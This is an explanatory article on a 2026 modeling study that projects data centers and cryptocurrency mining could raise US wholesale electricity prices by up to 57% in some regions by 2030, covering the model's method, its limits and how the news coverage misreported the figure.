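# The 2026 study projecting that data centers could raise US electricity costs by up to 57% by 2030

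## What did the study say, and what kind of price does it measure?

"Power System Costs and Emissions from Data Center and Cryptocurrency Mining Expansion..." is a US modeling study that seven researchers published on May 12, 2026, in *Environmental Research Letters* (DOI 10.1088/1748-9326/ae6c3d). The researchers estimated how the growth of data centers and cryptocurrency mines would affect the US power system by 2030. Data centers are buildings full of computers that run websites, cloud storage and artificial intelligence. Cryptocurrency mines are similar buildings whose computers perform calculations to earn digital currencies such as Bitcoin. Jeremiah Johnson, the corresponding author, and Anderson de Queiroz work at North Carolina State University (NC State); Joseph DeCarolis and Paulina Jaramillo at Carnegie Mellon University; Michael Blackhurst at the University of Pittsburgh; Daniel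 Posen at the University of Toronto; and Cameron Wade at Sutubra Research.

NC State's *Data Centers Are Driving Up Power Bills* projects that data centers could raise electricity costs by up to 57% in some regions by 2030, the figure that made the news. The national average increase is 6% to 29%, depending on the scenario, and carbon dioxide emissions from power plants rise by up to 28%. These figures come from the abstract, which the university printed with its press release.

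The study's cost figures are wholesale prices, which utilities and other large buyers pay generators for electricity. Households pay retail rates, which also cover the wires and other charges. The 57% is the largest increase for any region in any modeled scenario, and it compares 2030 with data center growth to 2030 without it. It is not a forecast that the average household's bill will be 57% higher than today.

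### From the power plant to the bill

A kilowatt (kW) measures how fast something uses electricity, and a kilowatt-hour (kWh) measures how much it uses over time. A one-kilowatt heater that runs for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour. A megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kilowatts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) put the grid power supplied to US data centers, including crypto mines, at about 64.4 GW in 2025. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) that data centers could use 649 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity, which equals a constant draw of about 74 GW.

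The retail electricity rate covers generation, transmission over high-voltage lines, and local distribution to homes and businesses. WSOC TV's *How data center demand is reshaping electricity costs across the US* (2026), an article by the energy supplier Shipley Energy, cites federal figures that put the average US residential rate at 17.3 cents per kWh in 2025, with 18.2 cents expected for 2026. The preliminary figure for July 2026 was 18.31 cents, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). Wholesale traders quote prices in dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh), and $10 per MWh equals one cent per kWh, so the July rate is about $183 per MWh, only part of which goes to generators.

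Data centers can also raise a bill without raising the wholesale price. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers may have to pay for the lines and equipment that bring power to a new data center, even where existing plants can supply it. A study of wholesale prices leaves out much of that cost, so a 57% rise in the wholesale price is neither an estimate of what data centers could add to a bill nor an upper limit on it.

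### The price of one more megawatt-hour

The researchers used a wholesale price called the locational marginal price (LMP), which is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour (MWh) at a given place and time. Suppose a region has three power plants that can each produce 1,000 MWh in an hour, with running costs of $20, $30 and $60 per MWh. The grid operator, which balances supply and demand, calls on the cheapest plants first. If customers need 1,800 MWh in that hour, the $30 plant supplies the last 800 MWh, so the LMP is $30 per MWh. Every running generator receives that price, including the $20 plant.

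Now data centers add 400 MWh of demand. The $60 plant has to start, so the LMP doubles to $60 for everyone who pays it, although demand has grown by only 22%. The average cost of running the plants rises only 15%, from about $24 to about $28 per MWh, because most of the power still comes from the two cheaper plants. The abstract's phrase "electricity costs" can therefore mislead, because a 57% rise in LMPs does not mean that generators spend 57% more to produce each megawatt-hour.

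(Real jumps need not be this abrupt. Given a few years, companies can build new plants and lines, and the study's model allows for that.)

Location affects the price because transmission lines have limited capacity. If the lines into a region are full, cheap power from elsewhere cannot reach it, and a more expensive local plant sets the price there while prices in neighboring regions stay low. Researchers can use these differences to look for local effects. *Local electricity price effects of Bitcoin mining in renewable-rich energy systems*, for example, compares LMPs in Texas counties with and without Bitcoin mines.

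LMPs also change from hour to hour, so a yearly figure has to be an average. Johnson and his colleagues weighted theirs by demand. They multiplied each price by the amount of electricity used at that price, added up the results, and divided by the total electricity used. If a region uses 1,000 MWh at $30 in one hour and 3,000 MWh at $50 in another, the simple average is $40 but the demand-weighted average is $45. Prices tend to be higher when people use more electricity, so the weighted average is closer to what buyers spend per MWh.

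### Who pays the wholesale price

Two grid operators, PJM and ERCOT, come up constantly in the debate over data centers. PJM, the country's largest, covers Washington, D.C., and 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, including Virginia. It has 67 million customers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *data center growth could increase electricity bills*. ERCOT covers most of Texas. Both run markets in which generators sell electricity at locational marginal prices (LMPs). PJM also has a capacity price, a separate payment to power plants for being available when demand peaks.

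How closely a customer's rate follows these markets depends largely on who owns the power plants. In many states the utility owns them, and state regulators set rates that let it recover its costs plus a permitted profit. Its customers pay mainly for building, fueling and running its own plants. If such a utility owned all three plants in the example above, its running costs per megawatt-hour would rise 15% while the LMP doubled.

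In other states, where lawmakers have separated power plants from local utilities, the utility or a competing retail supplier buys electricity on the market and passes the cost on to customers. In upstate New York, for example, the electricity supply charge on household bills moves with the local wholesale price. Long-term contracts can delay the effect, but a lasting rise in LMPs is hard for these customers to avoid.

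A state can combine the two arrangements. In Virginia, where the modeled increase is steepest, the largest utility, Dominion Energy, owns power plants and also buys and sells in PJM's market. This makes it harder to estimate a Virginia household's bill from the study.

### What the 57% is a percentage of

The projected increase of up to 57% almost certainly compares prices in two modeled futures, one with data center growth and one without, rather than a 2030 price with today's. The study's abstract gives the emissions increase "relative to a future with no data center growth." It does not repeat those words for prices, but it does refer to the cost "attributable to data center demand," and isolating that cost takes one model run with the added demand and one without it. *Electricity Grid Impacts of Rising Demand from Data Centers and Cryptocurrency Mining*, a June 2025 white paper by the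 same team (Wade, Blackhurst and colleagues), used the same logic. It attributed its estimated cost increase to "this demand growth" and compared emissions with a projection in which data center demand did not grow.

The 57% increase is relative to what the wholesale price would be in 2030 without data center growth, so the percentage alone does not show what electricity will cost that year. In an invented example, the wholesale price is $40 per MWh today. If new plants would have lowered it to $35 by 2030 without data center growth, a 57% increase would bring it to about $55, which is 37% above today's price. If expensive natural gas would have raised it to $45 instead, the same increase would bring it to about $71, or 77% above today's price.

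The 57% figure also applies to particular places. The model divides the lower 48 states into 26 regions that do not follow state borders. The NC State release lists eastern North Carolina and west Texas among the places with the largest increases. News reports that prices could rise 57% "in some states" are therefore approximate.

The national range of 6% to 29% comes from running the model under different assumptions, including ones about the price of natural gas and federal support for renewable energy, so it is not a margin of error around a single forecast. The 57% figure is for the region with the largest projected increase, and quoting it alone leaves out how much the result depends on those assumptions.

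All of these figures include cryptocurrency mining, so the 57% is not the effect of data centers alone, let alone of artificial intelligence, which is only part of what data centers do. Johnson said in the release that data centers account for most of the recent growth in demand and mining for less of it, so a headline that omits mining makes a smaller error than one that presents a wholesale price as an electricity bill.

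### From abstract to headline

The confusion between wholesale prices and bills started at the universities, a year before the journal article. In the 2025 white paper, Wade and colleagues estimated that wholesale electricity costs would rise by 8% nationally and by more than 25% in Central and Northern Virginia. They defined those costs as "demand-weighted marginal generation costs," which is close to the later paper's measure. They wrote that in most markets higher generation costs eventually reach everyone, and that a recent jump in PJM's capacity price would raise bills across its territory, but they did not estimate how much the modeled increases would add to a bill. Yet Carnegie Mellon University wrote in the headline of its announcement that data center growth could increase "electricity bills" by 8%, then referred to "generation costs" in the first sentence below it. That August,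 Axios told readers in *Data centers will cause higher electricity prices, study finds* (2025) to expect their electricity bills to rise by an average of 8%.

Much the same thing happened in 2026 with bigger numbers. The abstract calls the measure "demand-weighted locational marginal prices," a term few readers outside the industry would recognize as a wholesale price. Neither the abstract nor the release uses the word "wholesale." NC State put "Power Bills" in its headline, as did *New Study Looks at the Impact of Data Centers on Power Bills*, a copy of the release on the science news service AlphaGalileo. In the text, the university wrote of "power costs" and "electricity costs." The release is also unclear about the baseline. It first compares emissions with a future without data center growth, but a few paragraphs later it describes an increase of up to 28% "over the next three and a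 half years," as though the starting point were the present.

Some reporters understood what the figure meant. *Americans’ AI hate wave might just be gathering steam* (Bove, 2026), published in Fortune a week after the study, gave the full national range, called it a wholesale cost, placed the 57% in Virginia and mentioned cryptocurrency. *Data centers and crypto could hike power costs by 57% by 2030* (Gülen, 2026), published a day later, omitted "up to" and "some regions" from its headline but included both in its opening sentence.

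Other coverage was less precise. TechRadar's *Get ready for more bill rises* refers to "57% price hikes in energy bills" in its summary and "wholesale electricity costs" in its first paragraph, without explaining that they are different. It also says natural gas and coal would provide as much as 90% of the nation's energy, confusing the fuels that would meet the new demand with those that would supply the whole country.

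ConsumerAffairs strayed furthest from the study, reporting that household power bills "may climb by as much as 57% by 2030." It omitted the national range and didn't say that the 57% figure was regional or that it measured wholesale prices. Its readers could reasonably have concluded that a $150 monthly bill might become $235 anywhere in the country. Freiberger's headline, *Your Electric Bill Could Jump 57% by 2030*, made a similar claim. His article says the 57% figure is regional and gives the national range of 6% to 29%, but it presents both as increases in "the bills hitting your mailbox within six years," even though 2030 was less than four years away.

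Johnson himself gave journalists some reason to connect the study to power bills when he told Bove that being close to large data centers "leads to local increase in power bills." It is reasonable to expect bills to rise, since higher wholesale prices tend to reach customers. But the published percentages are for wholesale prices, and converting them to changes in bills takes a further calculation.

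By November, other researchers had cited the figure. Newkirk and colleagues correctly describe it as an increase of up to 57% "in some regions," but in the same sentence they give an estimate of what data centers could add to a Virginia household's monthly costs. They do not mention that the 57% refers to wholesale prices, while the Virginia estimate is part of a household bill.

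## How did the researchers calculate the price increases?

Johnson and his colleagues used a computer model to find the cheapest way of supplying the country's electricity in 2030, and calculated the price of electricity from that solution. They ran the model with and without the growth of data centers and cryptocurrency mines, then compared the two prices.

The researchers used a capacity expansion model, which selects the power plants and transmission lines to build and the ones to run each hour. Johnson said in NC State's release that it tracks hourly supply and demand in each of its 26 regions. In the team's 2025 white paper, Wade and colleagues named their software, Temoa, and referred readers to *Process and Policy Insights from an Intercomparison of Open Electricity System Capacity Expansion Models* (Schivley, Barone and colleagues, 2024) for the full configuration. Wade and Blackhurst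 also worked on that paper, and its model also has 26 regions, so the 2026 model is very probably an update of the same one, though some settings may have changed.

### What goes into the model

Temoa (Tools for Energy Model Optimization and Analysis) is open-source software whose developers publish their code and data so that others can check the results. It models the energy system as a network in which fuel flows to power plants and electricity flows to customers. The user enters the cost, efficiency and emissions of each technology, and a solver finds the cheapest combination that meets demand. The calculation is a linear program, which assumes that costs and limits scale in proportion to quantities, so twice as much gas capacity costs twice as much to build. This simplification lets a computer solve very large problems.

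Schivley and his colleagues merged the regions of an Environmental Protection Agency planning model into 26 and linked them with transmission lines, each with a starting capacity, a rate of energy loss and a cost of expansion. An earlier Temoa study, *US Energy-Related Greenhouse Gas Emissions in the Absence of Federal Climate Policy* (2019), treated the continental United States as a single region, which cannot show whether prices rise faster in Virginia than in Texas. To keep the problem manageable, Schivley's team grouped similar fossil-fuel plants within each region.

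The researchers' basic setup covers 52 weeks of hourly demand and weather, or 8,736 hours. It plans in stages, the first ending in 2027 and the next in 2030. Each stage adds enough capacity to meet demand in that stage's final year, without accounting for later years. The options include gas plants, nuclear reactors, wind, solar and batteries.

### The planning problem

For a single year, and leaving out batteries, the solver looks for the plants, lines and hourly output that make this total as small as possible:

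$$\min \; \sum_{r,k} F_{rk}K_{rk} \;+\; \sum_{r,s} G_{rs}T_{rs} \;+\; \sum_{r,k,t} c_{rk}\,q_{rkt}$$

*r* and *s* stand for regions, *k* for a type of plant and *t* for an hour. *K* is the plants' capacity, and *F* is its yearly cost per megawatt. *T* is the capacity of transmission lines, and *G* is its yearly cost per megawatt. *q* is the electricity the plants generate, and *c* is their running cost per megawatt-hour, which is mostly fuel. For an existing plant, *F* covers only upkeep, because closing the plant would not recover its construction cost.

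Without constraints the cheapest plan would be to build and run nothing. The most important constraint is that supply must equal demand, *D*, in every region and every hour:

$$\sum_{k} q_{rkt} + \sum_{s}\left[(1-\ell_{sr})f_{srt} - f_{rst}\right] = D_{rt}$$

Here *f* is the power flowing from one region to another and *ℓ* is the share lost on the way. A region can therefore meet its demand with its own plants or with imports, minus whatever it exports. Plants cannot generate more than their available capacity, and lines cannot carry more than theirs:

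$$0 \le q_{rkt} \le a_{rkt}K_{rk} \qquad\qquad 0 \le f_{rst} \le T_{rs}$$

The factor *a* is the share of capacity available in that hour. For a solar farm it is zero at night.

Government policies add further constraints. A cap on a region's carbon dioxide, for example, has the form

$$\sum_{k,t} e_{k}\,q_{rkt} \le E_{r}$$

where *e* is the emissions per megawatt-hour and *E* is the cap. Schivley and his colleagues also included state requirements for clean electricity and minimum amounts of offshore wind.

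The solver must meet a fixed demand for electricity, except that it may leave customers without power at a penalty of $5,000 per MWh. The price can therefore reach $5,000 per MWh in a severe shortage but cannot go above it. Data centers use whatever amount the researchers enter, however expensive electricity becomes.

### How a price comes out of a cost calculation

Suppose that demand in one region rises by one megawatt-hour in one hour. The cheapest plan for the whole system now costs slightly more. Economists call that extra cost the shadow price of the demand constraint, usually written as λ (lambda):

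$$\lambda_{rt} = \frac{\partial C^{*}}{\partial D_{rt}}$$

*C\** is the lowest total cost the solver can find, and λ is how much *C\** rises when demand in one region and hour rises by one unit. A locational marginal price (LMP) measures this extra cost, so λ is the model's LMP. The solver produces one λ for each of 26 regions in each of 8,736 hours, or about 227,000 prices for each modeled year. This is a standard way to get prices from an energy model. IIASA, a research institute in Austria, defines commodity prices in its MESSAGEix model similarly.

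A small example shows what λ depends on. A region without outside connections has 10 GW of plants that cost $25 per MWh to run, 5 GW at $40 and 3 GW of old coal plants at $60. Demand is 14 GW around the clock. The $25 plants run at full capacity and the $40 plants supply the remaining 4 GW. The $40 plants have 1 GW to spare and would supply one more megawatt-hour, so λ is $40 per MWh.

The same answer follows from a condition that every plant in use must satisfy at the lowest-cost solution:

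$$\lambda_{rt} = c_{rk} + \mu_{rkt}$$

The new symbol, μ (mu), is the saving from having one more megawatt of that type of plant in that hour. It is zero for the $40 plants, which have spare capacity. For the $25 plants it is $15, because another megawatt of them would replace power that costs $40.

Now data centers raise demand to 16 GW. The two cheaper groups can supply only 15 GW, so coal plants supply the last gigawatt and λ rises 50%, from $40 to $60 per MWh. As in the earlier three-plant example, the average running cost rises much less, by about 9%, from about $29.3 to $31.9 per MWh.

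A dispatch model can only run existing plants, while a capacity expansion model can also build new ones. Suppose a new gas plant running all year costs $55 per MWh, of which $30 is fuel and other running costs and $25 is construction and upkeep. That is less than the $60 for coal, so the model builds 1 GW of gas and leaves the coal plants idle. The price then averages $55, enough to pay for the new plant, and the increase is 37.5% instead of 50%. If higher construction costs raised the total for the new plant to $65, the coal plants would run instead and the price would be $60.

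Much of the 2025 result depended on this choice. Wade and colleagues found that in regions with few renewable resources and fast-growing demand, running old coal plants more was cheaper in the short run than building gas or nuclear plants. DeCarolis (2025) wrote in *Rising Demand, Rising Stakes for the Electricity Grid* that data center demand kept open more than 25 GW of coal capacity in parts of PJM that might otherwise have retired.

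For that to happen, the model must close plants when they are no longer worth their upkeep. If it closed them at a fixed age, the same coal plants would shut with or without data centers. Schivley and colleagues tried both rules and found that this choice affected the results more than any other setting they tested. Under existing policies, about half of the country's coal capacity shut almost immediately in the model when plants could close for economic reasons. Any modeled no-growth case therefore depends on a judgment about how readily owners close old plants, a decision that in practice also involves regulators and politics.

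Power plants can also recover their construction costs through high prices in a few hours of the year. For example, a gas turbine might cost $88,000 a year per megawatt to finance and maintain but run for only 100 hours, when demand peaks. To cover its costs, it needs the price in those hours to exceed its running cost by an average of $880 per MWh, which adds about $10 per MWh to the average price over the year.

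In PJM, a turbine like this would earn part of that money from the capacity price. The setup that Schivley and his colleagues describe has no such payment and no requirement to keep plants in reserve, so the entire cost ends up in the LMP. Temoa can include a reserve requirement. *Open Source Energy System Modeling Using Break-Even Costs to Inform State-Level Policy* (2020), a North Carolina study, required total capacity to exceed peak demand by at least 15%. Such a requirement has its own shadow price, which takes part of the cost of new plants out of the LMP. If the team kept the basic setup in 2026, its modeled prices already include some costs that PJM's customers pay through the capacity price, so adding the full rise in the capacity price would count those costs twice.

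### From hourly prices to a percentage

The hourly prices still have to become one number for each region, the demand-weighted average:

$$P_r = \frac{\sum_t \lambda_{rt}D_{rt}}{\sum_t D_{rt}}$$

For the national average, the sums run over all the regions as well. The increase over the no-growth case is then

$$\text{increase} = 100 \times \frac{P^{\text{growth}} - P^{\text{no growth}}}{P^{\text{no growth}}}$$

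Data centers change both electricity prices and the amount of electricity each region uses, and a change in use alone can move the weighted average price. Suppose two regions each use 100 million MWh, one at $40 per MWh and the other at $60, for an average of $50. Adding 50 million MWh of data center demand to the more expensive region raises the average to $52, or 4%, even if neither region's price changes. Using the same weights in both cases removes this effect.

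Within a single region, the bias probably goes the other way, because data centers run day and night and so give more weight to the cheap hours when other customers are asleep. A bias of a few percentage points would matter little for an increase of 57%, but it would be a large share of a 6% national increase.

### How much electricity will data centers use?

The demand figures go into the model as assumptions. For the 2025 version, Wade and colleagues started from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report, which covers the years 2014 to 2028, and extended its figures with logistic curves. A logistic curve rises quickly at first and levels off as it approaches a maximum:

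$$D(t) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-g(t-t_0)}}$$

*M* is the maximum, *g* is the initial growth rate and *t*₀ is the year in which demand reaches half the maximum. The team assumed growth of 23% a year and a maximum of 1,200 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year for data centers, and growth of 30% a year and a maximum of 600 TWh a year for cryptocurrency mining. A terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours.

On the data center curve, demand of 200 TWh would triple to 600 TWh in seven years. Without the maximum, growth at the same rate would take it to about 1,000 TWh. The maximum therefore has a large effect within the study period, although no one knows whether or where demand for computing will level off.

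The researchers then allocated this demand by location. In 2025 they combined state-level data on electricity use and data center capacity with projections for smaller parts of the grid. They assigned Central and Northern Virginia an additional 100 TWh by 2030, equal to a constant draw of about 11.4 GW.

The team drew on newer research for the 2026 study, and Bove reported that the study's scenarios are based on existing demand forecasts. Under these assumptions, data centers could use up to a fifth of US electricity in 2030, according to TechRadar. The 2025 white paper had cited an estimate of 9%.

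Forecasts of data center demand are very uncertain. In their 2026 update of the Berkeley Lab report, Smith and colleagues estimate that demand in 2030 will be between 521 and 843 TWh. Their estimate rose from 649 to 782 TWh when they assumed that AI servers are used more heavily and draw more power while idle. That 133 TWh increase is larger than the total the 2025 model added in Central and Northern Virginia.

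### What the scenarios vary

Because many inputs are uncertain, the team solved the model under several sets of assumptions. In its public descriptions of the 2026 study, the team mentions varying four assumptions besides demand growth, each of which changes a particular part of the planning problem.

| What the researchers changed | Where it enters the model |
|---|---|
| Price of natural gas | Running cost (*c*) of gas plants |
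| Cost of building gas plants | Yearly cost (*F*) of new gas capacity |
| Federal incentives for renewable electricity, absent or restored | Yearly cost (*F*) or running cost (*c*) of wind and solar |
| Location of data centers and mines, concentrated or spread out | Demand (*D*) in each region |

Every scenario needs its own no-growth case because cheap gas, for instance, lowers electricity prices with or without data centers. The abstract suggests that the team modeled such cases, at least for gas prices, since it describes how gas prices affect emissions "before considering data center demand."

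As a result, the percentages from different scenarios are measured from different starting prices, and a scenario with a smaller percentage increase can have higher prices. Suppose data centers add $10 per MWh in two scenarios. If the price without them is $30, the increase is 33% and customers pay $40. If gas is more expensive and the price without them is $45, the increase is only 22%, but customers pay $55.

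In the incentive scenarios, Schivley and his colleagues treat the tax credit for each megawatt-hour of wind or solar power as a negative running cost. The credit is worth $27.50 per MWh during a plant's first ten years, so it can lower the price directly. It also leads the solver to build more wind and solar farms, which displace more expensive plants. But taxpayers fund the credit, and the wholesale price doesn't include that cost. A smaller price increase with incentives is therefore partly a real saving and partly a transfer of costs from electricity bills to the federal budget.

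The 2025 version had no such comparison. It assumed that the credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 climate law, would stay in force. After Congress rolled back much of the law, Evolved Energy Research, a consultancy that Wade had joined, warned that the 2025 projections might significantly understate the increase in costs. The researchers avoided this problem in 2026 by running the model both with and without incentives.

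### What the model leaves out

Schivley and his colleagues gave the same inputs to Temoa and three other models, and the total system costs of the resulting plans differed by only 0.2% to 0.3%. A programming error in Temoa is therefore unlikely to explain the price increases. But the team compared costs, capacity, generation and emissions, not LMPs, and any errors in the shared inputs would have affected all four models.

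The comparison also gives a reason to trust the national figures more than the regional ones. When the researchers shortened the modeled year from 52 weeks to 20, the choice of plants changed proportionally more within regions than across the country. Regional maximums such as the 57% are among the details of a plan, and the researchers warned against treating the details of any one plan as fixed, because quite different plans can cost nearly the same.

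One of several differences between the model and real markets is that every plant in the model sells at cost, while real owners submit offers and may ask for more if they know the grid cannot do without their plants. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, caution that shadow prices from their own dispatch model are a "competitive marginal-cost benchmark" and not a prediction of market prices. The same is true of prices from Temoa. If owners added a steady 10% to their costs, the percentage increase would stay the same, since prices in both cases would be 10% higher. If data centers made supplies so tight that owners could add more, the model would understate the increase.

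Where utilities own the plants and no organized market exists, there may be no wholesale price to compare with the model's. Nobody posts or pays the shadow price in these places, but Kay and colleagues point out that it still represents the cost of serving one more megawatt-hour.

The basic Temoa setup also assumes that power plants never break down or close for maintenance. It lets coal and nuclear plants adjust their output at any speed and with no start-up costs. These assumptions make the modeled grid more capable than the real one, which probably makes prices too low in the hours when supplies are tightest and additional demand matters most.

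The model also leaves out congestion within regions. Grid operators calculate LMPs at thousands of points, while the model has one hourly price for each of its 26 regions. In the model, local lines never limit the flow of electricity within a region. A bottleneck beside a cluster of data centers in Northern Virginia would therefore not affect the modeled price, even if it doubled the actual price nearby.

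Construction delays may be the most serious omission, if the 2026 team did not correct it. The solver is given data centers' 2030 electricity demand in advance and adds enough capacity to meet it. But Wade and colleagues wrote that a new data center can connect to the grid in 18 to 24 months, while approval for a new power plant takes three to five years. Temoa users can limit how quickly a technology expands, but Schivley and his colleagues list no limit on the number of gas plants that could open by 2030. The research firm Rhodium Group did model connection backlogs and the shortage of gas turbines, and found that data centers would change the country's generating capacity very little by 2030. If companies cannot build in time, existing plants must generate more electricity, which accounts for the difference between the $55 and $60 prices in the example above.

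The 2026 scenarios with more expensive gas plants cover some of this, because a turbine shortage raises the plants' cost, but they don't cover plants that can't open by 2030 at any price.

The model assumes that data centers never reduce their demand, which probably makes the price increases too large. Real data centers might switch to their own generators or postpone some computing during the few hours a year when power is most expensive, and cryptocurrency mines can shut down even more easily. Wade and colleagues mentioned this flexibility as a policy option and called its technical feasibility uncertain. Even a little flexibility could remove some of the most expensive hours from the average. Most of the model's other omissions tend to make the increases too small, but no one has measured the net effect.

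### Growth curves or actual building sites?

Kay and colleagues have a different criticism of the 2025 version: that Wade and colleagues lacked detailed data on where and when data centers would open and assumed fixed growth rates instead. Kay and colleagues use a commercial database of existing and planned sites.

The description is slightly unfair, since growth on a logistic curve slows down and the team used state-level data to divide up the demand. But the main point holds, because a curve fitted to national totals doesn't show whether a particular campus will open in Virginia in 2028 or in Ohio in 2031, which can matter more for a regional price than the national total.

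The 2026 study partly answers the objection with scenarios that spread the same kind of demand more broadly. The researchers found that location greatly affects regional price spikes but has very little effect on the national average. The geographic objection is therefore much stronger against the 57% figure than against the range of 6% to 29%. However, these hypothetical scenarios don't show that companies will actually build in the concentrated pattern, or how much electricity the data centers will need.

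Site data would not settle that either, because about a third of the data centers in the Dallas Fed team's database have no reported power capacity. The researchers had to estimate it, and they had no figures for how much of its capacity any site uses. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) bases its forecasts on operating data centers, construction in progress and announced plans. Its projections for data centers' share of US electricity by 2030 still range from 9% to 17%, because developers do not complete everything they announce.

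## Where would prices rise most, and what changes the result?

Modeled prices rise most in Virginia, where Bove reports an increase of up to 57%. NC State says increases are also especially large in New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware, Maryland, West Virginia, Ohio, eastern North Carolina and western Texas. In the release and the abstract, Johnson and his colleagues don't give separate figures for these places or say which scenarios produce the 57%, 29% and 6% figures, although their other findings narrow down the possibilities.

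If Wade and colleagues kept their 2025 regional boundaries in 2026, the ten places on the list amount to five or six of the model's 26 regions, three of them in PJM. The 2025 boundaries put parts of Virginia in one region and all of Pennsylvania, Maryland, Delaware, New Jersey, Ohio and West Virginia in two others. Each region has one price per hour, so the model cannot produce a separate figure for Delaware. Eastern North Carolina is probably on the list because Dominion also serves the northeastern corner of that state, which would put it in the Virginia region.

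### Why Virginia?

Virginia has the country's largest concentration of data centers. Hafner (2026), in *Study reveals just how much energy Virginia's data centers use*, reported in November that the major ones use enough electricity for roughly 2 million homes. At about 11,000 kWh a year per home, that is 22 terawatt-hours (TWh). The 2025 model added 100 TWh of demand in Central and Northern Virginia by 2030, more than four times as much. The 22 TWh excludes smaller data centers, but Virginia's modeled price still depends on extraordinary growth within a few years. If construction is slower than modeled, the price increase will be smaller.

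The region has few cheap ways to supply that much power. Bove reports that where renewable development is slow or constrained, as in Virginia, old fossil-fuel plants stay open longer and customers rely on imports from neighboring states. The 25 GW of coal capacity that DeCarolis described in 2025 could generate all 100 TWh at less than half its maximum output.

*Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, questions the coal result, asking why expensive coal plants would meet the new demand when companies could build efficient gas plants. The answer is that the owner of an old coal plant has already paid for its construction, so running it can cost less than building and running a new gas plant.

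The preference for coal is a result of the model, although the AEI writer calls it an assumption. It does depend on the costs that the researchers entered, which people can reasonably dispute. DeCarolis himself told Axios that most utilities are concentrating on new gas plants in the short term and hope to add nuclear plants later. The gas plants would affect the study's result only if they opened by 2030. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (Carter, King and colleagues, 2026) found that little new supply would arrive by then, so existing gas and coal plants would run more.

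Imports explain why prices also rise in the states around Virginia. When power flows from one region to another, the cheapest plan satisfies this condition:

$$(1-\ell)\,\lambda_{\text{importer}} = \lambda_{\text{exporter}} + \nu$$

As before, λ is the price in each region and ℓ is the share of power lost in transmission. ν (nu) is the saving from one more megawatt of transmission capacity in that hour, which is zero when the line has spare capacity.

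Suppose that a neighboring region's price is $48 per MWh and the line loses 4% of the power. With room on the line, Virginia's price is $48 divided by 0.96, or $50. Then Virginia's data centers expand. The neighbor starts more expensive plants to serve them, and its price rises to $57.60. If the line still had room, Virginia's price would be $60. But if the line is full, a local plant has to supply the next megawatt-hour, perhaps at $75. Virginia's price has then risen by 50% and its neighbor's by 20%, even if the neighbor has no new data centers of its own. (In this case ν is $14.40, which is what another megawatt of line would save each hour. The model can add lines where the saving over a year exceeds their cost.)

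Emissions also rise in neighboring states. In the 2025 results, Virginia imported gas-fired power from eastern PJM and coal-fired power from western PJM. Carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in the western region, which includes plants in Ohio and West Virginia, rose from 0.42 to 0.48 tonnes. Wade and colleagues call this carbon leakage, because a limit on emissions in one state can move them to another instead of reducing them.

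### Texas

In the 2026 model, Texas meets new demand mainly with natural gas. A year earlier, the same team expected Texas to use more wind power, delivered over new transmission lines, and contrasted this with PJM's reliance on coal and gas.

The repeal of federal tax credits probably explains much of this change, because it made new wind farms more expensive for their owners. *Flexible data centers and grid lower costs higher emissions*, an MIT CEEPR working paper based on a separate model, has a similar result. When the researchers raised the cost of renewable power by 30%, the share of renewables in Texas fell to 21% and coal plants kept running. EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, also expects Texas to rely heavily on gas. In its February 2026 outlook, gas generation in ERCOT grows by 68 TWh between 2025 and 2027, or by 105 TWh if electricity demand is higher.

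West Texas may be among the places with the largest price increases because power there starts out cheap. When the lines leading east are full, wind farms there have few other buyers and the local price is low. If it averages $20 per MWh, a $10 increase is 50%, while the same increase would be only 25% in a region where power costs $40. West Texas could therefore have one of the largest percentage increases and still have cheaper power than most of the country. TechRadar attributes the increases in Virginia and Texas partly to limited renewable resources, which is a less likely explanation for west Texas because DeCarolis describes the wind in Texas as abundant.

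### What generates the added power?

Gas plants supply most of the added electricity unless Congress restores the incentives for renewable energy. These are the shares that journalists reported from the study:

| Source of added generation | Without incentives (Bove) | Range across scenarios (TechRadar) | With incentives (Bove) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | About 70% | 64% to 76% | About 41% |
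| Coal | Part of the other 30% | 12% to 14% | Not reported |
| Wind | Part of the other 30% | 7% to 12% | 29% |
| Solar | Part of the other 30% | 5% to 12% | 15% |

The percentages refer only to the generation that meets new demand from data centers and cryptocurrency mines, not to the whole US supply.

TechRadar's ranges almost certainly come from scenarios without incentives, which makes the two accounts consistent. TechRadar does not mention incentives when giving the ranges, but the shares with incentives, 41% for gas and 29% for wind, fall well outside them. Gas, wind and solar make up 85% of the added power with incentives, which leaves at most 15% for coal.

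Coal's share is small, but a coal plant that supplies only a few percent of a region's power can set the price for all of it.

EIA's forecast shows a similar pattern over a shorter period. With higher demand, US gas plants generate 94 TWh more in 2027 than in the agency's main forecast, and coal plants generate 31 TWh more. Coal generation still falls between 2025 and 2027, but by 5.0% instead of 9.3%. Data center growth can therefore slow the decline in coal use.

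### Federal incentives for renewable energy

If the incentives were restored, wind and solar farms would supply 44 of every 100 MWh of new demand, compared with 12 to 24 MWh without them. In the abstract, Johnson and his colleagues conclude that incentives would reduce both the price increase and the added emissions, but do not say by how much.

*Data Center Power Play* (2026), a modeling study by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that favors clean energy, estimates that bringing back the tax credits would lower electricity costs by 4%. That figure is the change in total cost, not in the part that data centers cause, so it isn't directly comparable to the results of Johnson's study.

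The scenarios without incentives match current law more closely. The One Big Beautiful Bill, which became law in July 2025, repealed most of the credits. (Bove mistakenly dates the repeal to 2026.) The low end of the national range may therefore depend on a policy the United States no longer has.

### Why gas prices matter in both directions

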